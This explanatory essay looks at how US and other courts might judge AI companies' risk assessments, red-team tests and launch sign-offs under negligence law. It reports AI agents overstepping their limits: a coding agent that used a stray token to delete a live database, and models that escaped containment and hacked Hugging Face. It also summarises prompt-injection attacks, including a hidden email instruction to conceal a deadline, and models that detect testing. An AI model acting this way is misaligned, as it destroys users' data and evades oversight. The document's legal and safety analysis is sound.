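# Reasonable care in deploying AI agents: how courts may judge risk assessments, red-teaming and sign-offs after harm

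## What a court has to decide after an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent that guesses wrong may delete something before anyone can check the guess, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would. When an agent's action harms somebody, that person can sue the companies behind it. In the United States, many of these claims fall under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, and the usual question is whether the companies took reasonable care. Their own safety documents are relevant to that question, including the risk assessment written before launch, the results of red-teaming (tests in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave), and the sign-off that let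 the agent go live. An incident from April 2026 illustrates how much a court would have to sort out.

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the PocketOS staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the company's data. It needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to another service that a program may act, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume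 turned out to hold the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and wrote that the company had contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing that Railway had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look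 unavailable. A number of small businesses therefore had a weekend of serious disruption, which is real harm but much less than Crane had feared.

Almost everyone involved could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had left a token with full access to its Railway account in a file the agent could read. Crane says that the token existed only to manage web domains, that Railway never warned it could also delete data, and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, but that Railway's process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. A court would have to determine who is correct, because the answer affects who looks careless. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API, which programs use, deleted data at once. Railway fixed this within days. Cursor had advertised "Destructive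 Guardrails" against this sort of event. When Crane first raised the alarm, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this." A plaintiff's lawyer would want to see those evals, which are tests of how a system behaves.

Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it produced a text listing the rules it had broken, which the press treated as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is rightly cautious about this text, because AI systems generate such explanations from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them. The text is therefore weak evidence of why the deletion happened, and logs are better. The wording of the rule it quotes still matters, because the rule forbids destructive *git* commands. Git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, so the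 ban does not obviously cover deleting a cloud volume.

### Developers, deployers and the missing employee

A *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent. A *deployer* is the company that uses an agent and decides its permissions and supervision. In this case, Anthropic developed the model and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, developed the agent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists PocketOS as the deployer. Railway was neither a developer nor a deployer, but the design of its API contributed as much as anything else to a bad guess resulting in the loss of a database.

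The labels can mislead if relied on too heavily. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that "developer" is too imprecise to base the whole analysis on, since a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and even the customer can each do part of the developing. Brinsa finds it more useful to ask who created the condition that allowed the harm and who could reasonably have prevented it. In the PocketOS incident, Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had. Instructions and access are separate controls, and the deployer usually controls access. That may partly explain why courts' answers so far have "consistently run toward the deploying entity", according to *AI and the Law*, an overview by the New York law firm Wilk Auslander that starts from the same incident. PocketOS doesn't fit this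 pattern neatly because the deployer was also the first victim, though it would still be a natural defendant for the rental firms.

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Courts have no such rule for software. Because an AI agent deleted the database, the plaintiff has to find fault with what people at the company did or failed to do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, described this difference after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test escaped their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Weil as writing that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had done it, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least for now".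 In California, a new statute, Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that they still have other defences, such as arguing that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove all four of its elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Teachers often split causation in two, so Newly Possible's *Torts notes*, from a law course, list five.

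*Duty* is the question of whether tort law holds this kind of defendant to a standard of care in this kind of case at all. PocketOS had contracts with its rental customers, but Cursor and Railway apparently had no dealings with them. Elizabeth Och, a litigator at Hogan Lovells, expects courts to look at the relationship between the parties, the degree of control the defendant had and the context in which it acted (*Negligence & AI*, 2026). Plaintiffs can sue the model maker, the integrator, the deployer and the platform together, then use the evidence to establish who controlled what. Victims like the rental firms face a further obstacle, because many American courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, with no injury to a person or to property. It is unsettled whether lost data counts as damage to property or as purely financial loss.

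*Breach*, one element of the claim, means that the defendant's precautions fell short of reasonable care. Courts often assess this by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. No single federal standard defines reasonable care for AI companies, and Och expects courts to assemble one from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and the company's own internal policies. Much also depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk beforehand. Defendants in a PocketOS case would have trouble arguing that unauthorised deletion was unforeseeable, because companies selling or using coding agents had already had warning of it. Nine months earlier, an agent from the coding platform Replit had wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies,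 during a freeze meant to prevent any change to it (Fortune, 2025).

*Causation* has a factual part, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and a legal part, whether the link between conduct and harm is close enough to justify liability. A narrower token, a confirmation step or a model that stopped to ask would each have prevented the PocketOS deletion, so several companies' omissions can each count as a factual cause of the same loss. Defendants will argue that somebody else's choices came between their conduct and the harm. Och thinks some courts will accept that such choices break the chain of causation, while others will treat a customer's overreliance on an AI system as foreseeable. Och also thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, because model behaviour is opaque and versions keep changing. This seems a little too pessimistic for agents. PocketOS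 could identify the exact command that deleted its data, which most people harmed by a chatbot's advice cannot do.

*Damage* is the loss itself, and its size depends a lot on luck. Without Railway's disaster backups, the claim would have been many times larger, even though the companies would have acted with the same care.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* gives the older name "liability without fault". Here it applies mainly to sellers of defective products, and courts use separate tests to decide what counts as a defect. One reason courts give for strict liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, is that a business is often better able to bear the loss or insure against it.

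The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable for what their agents do under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Donald Hawthorne warns in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may not be an adequate framework if even reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders, because a careful company would owe its victims nothing.

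Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter, usually when the conduct was reckless or worse. According to Justia's summary, the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages must be reasonable and proportionate to the harm.

### Who decides

In an American court, the judge decides whether a duty exists and whether the case goes forward. The defendant can move to dismiss early on, and the judge then assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would, the parties go through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Risk assessments and test results usually surface at this stage. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

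Claims that survive pretrial motions go to trial, where the jury normally decides whether the company breached its duty of care. The jury also decides what caused the harm, how much the loss was worth and, in many states, what share of the fault each party bears. Juries rarely give reasons, so a verdict against a company shows that the jurors thought it careless but seldom shows which document persuaded them.

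*Benavides v. Tesla* is a related case that reached a jury verdict. In 2019 George McGee was driving in Florida with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and Tesla still had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. The case then went to a federal appeals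 court, where the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Autopilot needs a driver to supervise it, so it is not quite an agent in the sense used here, but the jury still had to divide blame between a careless user and the maker of an automated system. It did so six years after the crash, knowing the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

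Most civil suits in the United States end before a verdict, many of them in settlement. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled suits over harm to young users. A settlement leaves no ruling on reasonable care, but the safety documents still affect the amount, because lawyers on both sides decide what to offer or accept by guessing how a jury would judge those documents.

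Contracts can remove the jury. An earlier version of Cursor's terms of service, quoted by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, sent disputes to an arbitrator, with more limited discovery than in court and very limited review afterwards. In August 2026 Cursor replaced arbitration with litigation in Texas, according to a ConductAtlas change record (2026). Such terms bind Cursor's customers but would not ordinarily bind a car rental firm that had never agreed to them. Outside the United States, negligence claims are mostly decided without a jury anyway. Judges alone decide them in Singapore and most of the European Union, and nearly always in England.

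### Reasoning without many judgments

Very few cases about AI agents have reached judgment, and Wilk Auslander describes the case law on harm from autonomous AI as "sparse". On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). The same month, a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers over a series of agent incidents. These suits will not soon change that, because neither is an ordinary negligence claim for compensation. California alleges public nuisance, and the nonprofits seek court orders under a consumer and competition statute, as the title of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) suggests. England does not yet have a body of decisions either. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published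 a legal statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, described in Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, but the statement does not bind judges. Anyone predicting how courts will treat an AI company's safety documents therefore has to reason from established doctrine, related cases like *Benavides*, and experiments on how people judge risk and blame.

PocketOS got its data back, which makes it an awkward case to reason with. An invented one with round numbers is easier.

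Suppose a company's AI agent maintains customers' databases and does 100,000 tasks a year. In tests before launch, the agent deleted data without authorisation in 2 of 10,000 tasks. One such deletion in 20 causes a lasting loss of $1 million to a third party. A manager signed the launch form.

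## What risk assessments, red-team tests and sign-offs show about an agent

The hypothetical company has a complete file, with a risk assessment, test results and a signed launch form. Real companies often combine these in one long report that describes the tests and ends with a decision to release. They are easier to judge separately, because a company can test well and then assess the risk badly, or do both well but have the form signed by someone who hasn't read the test results or the assessment.

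### Risk assessments

At a developer, a safety team usually writes the risk assessment, and senior managers use it to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. It covers what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that would be, and what the company has done about it. The large AI laboratories publish versions of theirs. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. In a *risk report*, the developer uses such tests to argue how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with sabotage by the model. It describes how this might happen, then assesses the risk using Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards and the results of tests before deployment.

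That report covered Claude Opus 4.6, the model running the agent that deleted PocketOS's database two months later. It would have been of little use to a lawyer for the car rental firms, because Anthropic was writing about catastrophic risks rather than harms like a weekend of lost bookings. The report was also about the model, whereas the deletion depended on a stray token, Cursor's guardrails and Railway's API. Only PocketOS could have checked which files its agent could read. A deployer's risk assessment can be as short as a page listing what the agent can reach, what it might do by mistake and how to undo it. For most claims by injured outsiders, that page will be more relevant than the laboratory's report.

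Few companies publish safety results for the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) used public sources to document 30 widely used agents and gave each company four weeks to correct its entries. Only four agents had a system card of their own, rather than one for the underlying model. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 240 safety entries, eight per agent, 135 were empty because the researchers found nothing public. Enterprise agents, which businesses set up to work on things like customer records, had the highest share of empty entries, at 69 of 104. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, and a court could order it to disclose them. A deployer choosing a product can't compel disclosure, so many deployers probably assess the risk without knowing how often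 the agent fails.

Even a detailed risk report may rate the risk only in words. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody could check either rating against events. The same report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 report while they were still off, so somebody has to check that the safeguards a report lists are running.

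Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Public versions do leave out some material deliberately. Anthropic removed text from a 2025 pilot report if it might help people misuse its models or was commercially sensitive, but showed its reviewers the full version.

In November 2026 one of those reviewers, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, corrected the August report's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that account. Anthropic told the public that research was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two.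 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was defensible but understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

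METR had also objected to the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* argues that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate the work completely. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

The value of an outside review depends on what the company lets the reviewers see and publish. For the November work, METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review,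 though it made no redactions. Both count as external review, so a lawyer should ask what a company's reviewers were allowed to see and publish.

### Red-team tests

Red-teaming produces numbers, which are more useful than a rating in words but easier to misread. A developer's own staff, hired specialists or a crowd of volunteers attack the agent and record which attacks succeed. Engineers use the results to decide what to fix before launch. A typical test report lists the scenarios, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

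Some of the largest published tests come from competitions run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The participants used *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

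Participants in the competition succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

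These percentages depend heavily on what the testers counted. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. Concealment makes little difference to a person whose data has been lost. The rate also depends on the denominator, because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions, and a company could accurately report either figure.

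### What two failures in 10,000 tests mean

In tests, the invented company's agent deleted data without authorisation in 2 of 10,000 tasks. At that rate, it would do so about 20 times in a year of 100,000 tasks. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two failures, and chance could have changed that count considerably.

The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000. At the upper limit, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing two failures or fewer, and at the lower limit, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. Over 100,000 tasks a year, this range corresponds to an average of between 2 and 72 deletions. A manager who read "0.02% failure rate" on the launch form would not have known that the range was so wide.

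Perfect results have the same weakness. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. So if the company had seen no deletions in 10,000 tests, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30 deletions a year. To show with 95% confidence that the agent deletes data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

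All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real work. Running the same 50 tasks 200 times each gives 10,000 tests, but it covers far fewer situations than 10,000 different tasks would. A precise figure can also come from conditions unlike those in real use. For agents that use software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. They measured it in a competition where attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, and Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single-turn attack could achieve.

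However, real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have about a 39% chance of at least one success, and 500 have about a 92% chance. In practice, weaknesses are less evenly spread. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and failed in the other 24.

### From the test bench to real use

An agent that causes harm may differ in several ways from the one the company tested. The simplest example is a difference in permissions. An agent tested without a live token cannot misuse one during the test, so if it later finds one, as PocketOS's agent did, even months of careful testing may not show what it will do with that access.

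New tools also change the risk. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called software tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. If a company tested the first setup and then gave customers the second, its test report would understate the attack success rate by nearly half.

Developers also replace the model, so earlier test results may no longer apply. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a fixed set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The old figure would be wrong for an agent that now runs on the newer model, and another update could raise the rate again. Even a new system card can be slightly out of date. METR (2026) published the summary it supplied for the Claude Mythos 5.2 card on 9 November, but the summary used observations from 23 September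 of an early snapshot of the model.

Attackers adapt to defences, and Dziemian and colleagues point to recent attacks that easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. Test rates for ordinary mistakes, like the deletions in the invented case, should be more reliable than rates for deliberate attacks because accidents don't adapt, provided the permissions stay the same. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and METR (2026) treated this as a weakness in the evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

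A failed test is better evidence of how an agent will behave in deployment than a passed one. If an agent deletes a database in a test, the company knows the agent can do so, even if the exact rate is uncertain. The test record also shows that the company knew, which matters in a negligence claim.

### Sign-offs

A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or committee that a system may be deployed. The signer is typically a product manager, a security officer or a review board, and the record gives the version, the date and any conditions. It rarely shows how much the signer read, how long they took or whether they could have said no.

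Many agents also ask a person to sign off on individual risky actions, such as running a command or making a payment, often many times a day. A company can list these approvals as a safeguard in its risk assessment. Most recent evidence on human approval concerns these small decisions. It applies to launch decisions only by analogy, because a programmer answering a prompt has seconds to think, while a launch committee has days.

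The evidence on human approval of agents' actions is not very encouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed every action in advance because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt was no help. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. People seldom report accidents that a prompt prevented, so these reports show how approval fails but not how often it works.

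Human reviewers who are asked to approve too many actions may start approving them without reading, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a hypothetical example to argue that, for this reason, a safeguard that refers five hundred actions a day to a reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five. A company that offers thousands of recorded approvals as proof of supervision may therefore be giving evidence that supervision was lacking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue and should not be taken for growing trust.

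*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, can affect even a reviewer who has only one thing to review. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were able to look up cases, but they kept defending the brief after others questioned whether the decisions existed. A manager who has to approve a launch based on a long, well-written risk report faces a similar temptation and may be less able to check the report.

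Some people supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who do this review approval requests less closely, so the two safeguards together give less protection than the sum of what each would give alone. Only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited their agents' actions. After an accident, the rest might struggle to show what they had approved.

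Approval probably works best when requests are rare and their consequences are obvious. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A single approval request showing the price would very likely have prevented this. Approval requests are less useful when the harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines actions that look acceptable alone but complete something the user had ruled out. It proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect next to the user's original intent.

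### Telling an informative document from an empty one

Suppose the invented company's launch form reads: "Agent tested extensively. Residual risk low. Approved." A reader could not tell whether the company expected 20 deletions a year or 2,000. An informative form would state the failure rate (2 unauthorised deletions in 10,000 tasks), its interval (0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000) and what counted as a deletion.

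It would also show that the tests covered the real setting, by naming the model version, tools and permissions used and recording any differences from what customers would get. If the testers gave the agent read-only access to most of the databases, but the version on sale can also change the data, the failure rate they measured is for a safer product.

Each finding needs either a fix followed by a new test, or a stated reason for leaving it alone. Suppose the company adds a confirmation step before deletions and runs another 10,000 tasks without a failure. That result isn't conclusive, because even if the fix had done nothing and the true failure rate were still 2 per 10,000, there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing no failures. The company would learn more by repeating each of the two tasks that went wrong many times with the confirmation step in place.

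A sign-off has value as evidence only if the signer had the power to refuse. Useful evidence of that power would include enough time and expertise to question the results, written authority to delay a launch, and a history of sometimes using it. A manager may have approved every launch for three years because the engineers were very careful, but one recorded refusal would be better evidence that the manager could refuse.

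## How negligence law judges precautions and foreseeability

The hypothetical company's tests give a rough idea of how often its agent will delete data without authorisation. In a negligence case, a court also has to decide what the company should have done about that risk. American lawyers usually approach that question through a case about a barge.

### The Carroll Towing formula

In January 1944 a tug crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when several broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

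Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was full of wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P × L has to mean the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Jurors also have to judge that expected loss as it stood before the accident, which is hard when they know the accident happened.

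The invented company has 20 deletions a year, each with a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Having a person approve every deletion would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 80% of the expected loss, or $800,000, so reasonable care requires it. A second review of every task would cost another $250,000 a year and halve the remaining $200,000 expected loss, saving $100,000. Reasonable care does not require the second review, even though it would prevent some deletions.

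The result depends on what the company is already doing:

| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Expected loss prevented (P × L) | Does care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of deletions, with no other safeguard | $300,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Second review, added to approval | $250,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Second review, with no approval step | $250,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Both, judged as a package | $550,000 | $900,000 | Apparently yes |

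The last row is misleading because approval accounts for most of the benefit, and the second review still costs more than it saves. Courts should therefore apply the formula to one precaution at a time. If a customer lost data despite the approval step, the customer's lawyer would have to show that adding the second review was worth the cost.

These calculations treat the failure rate of 2 per 10,000 as known, but the company's tests only place it between 0.24 and 7.2 per 10,000. Approval is worth its cost if the rate is above 0.75, and adding the second review is worth it if the rate is above 5. Both thresholds fall inside the interval, so the company may have needed neither precaution, only approval, or both. A court would probably use the best estimate of 2, but a company that had run more tests would have a firmer basis for refusing the second review.

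### How courts use the formula

Jurors seldom see the formula. California's standard instruction has them decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation, as Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Lawyers still use the formula's reasoning when they tell jurors how little the missing precaution would have cost and how bad the harm could be. Judges use the formula more openly, mainly when they decide a case without a jury or review a verdict.

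Hand didn't expect anyone to put numbers into his formula, because he thought the statistics needed to estimate probability, though possible in theory, were never available (*Moisan v. Loftus*, 1949). For AI agents, such statistics sometimes exist. A company that runs 10,000 test tasks has an estimate of P, which an expert witness can present alongside the cost of an approval step. Trials about agents may therefore involve more arithmetic than most negligence trials.

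Some critics object to weighing costs against harm at all. According to Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that tort law should prevent physical harm as far as reasonably possible, rather than only when prevention is worth its cost. Under the formula, the invented company can skip the second review, keep the savings, and leave outsiders facing $200,000 a year in expected losses from a risk they never agreed to. This objection is more persuasive for injuries than for lost data, because money can make up for most lost data.

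Others complain that the formula covers precautions but not the decision to release an agent. Gabriel Weil argued in 2026 that negligence law cannot deal with harmful behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no court could name a reasonable precaution that the developer had missed. Weil therefore prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has similarly said that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer had defended dangerous behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

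Ramakrishnan's reply works well for a model with a serious known risk but less well for a useful agent with a small known risk, because few courts would say the company should never have sold such an agent.

### Foreseeability at three stages

A company can't take precautions against a risk that nobody could have recognised. American courts therefore consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and *proximate cause*, which is the legal part of causation.

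The best-known case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty, because nobody would have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that the jury should decide foreseeability as part of proximate cause.

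States still disagree about when a defendant owes a duty of care. According to Abungu, courts in Oregon effectively presume that there is a duty, while courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong policy reasons against it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a defendant there a better chance of ending the case before it reaches a jury.

A plaintiff can prove breach without showing that anyone could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they created the same dangers, though they will owe very different damages. Likewise, a company that gives an agent unrestricted access to live data is equally careless whether the agent deletes an old log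 file or the whole customer database.

To decide proximate cause, jurors ask whether the harm was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange or the victim was outside the group at risk. But courts sometimes accept strange chains of events. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

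### How to describe what happened

Whether harm counts as foreseeable often depends on how generally the judge or jury describes the event. In the PocketOS case, a lawyer for the car rental firms would say that a coding agent with access to live systems may destroy data. Most software engineers would have agreed with that in April 2026. A defence lawyer would say that an agent working in a test environment met a mismatched credential, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume through an API that required no confirmation. Nobody had foreseen that sequence of events. Both descriptions are accurate, and courts have no precise rule for choosing between them.

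The general description seems better here because the obvious precautions would have worked whatever led the agent to attempt the deletion, and nobody had to foresee the exact chain of events to see why they were useful. But a description can be too general. If the plaintiff only had to show that "an agent may cause harm", every harm would be foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would be useless.

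Singapore's courts have a clearer rule. The harm must be of a foreseeable type, but how it came about generally doesn't matter, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) report on the discussions of a working group it convened. The rule comes from *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was badly burned in the explosion. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not.

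Even so, lawyers can argue about what counts as a type of harm. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might not foresee theft but would foresee financial losses, if only from bad trades. This stretches the idea of a type quite far, and a court could reasonably treat the two as different risks, because bad trades hurt the deployer or its clients, while theft hurts strangers.

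### Can developers plead unpredictability?

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents*, against some other legal scholars, that negligence law can handle AI even when developers can't explain why an agent did something. Only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, so it is enough that a developer or deployer can expect the system to make errors and can tell roughly what damage those errors would do. Herbosch thinks this is easy with current AI because each system does a limited range of tasks. For example, a self-driving car may crash, and a diagnostic tool may misread a scan.

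Herbosch concedes that more general systems might cause unforeseeable categories of harm. That concession matters more now than in 2025, since the same agent can write code, send emails and spend money. But every publicised incident makes similar harm easier to foresee. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers could hardly call hacking by an agent unimaginable. Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause, arguing that developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the particular harm.

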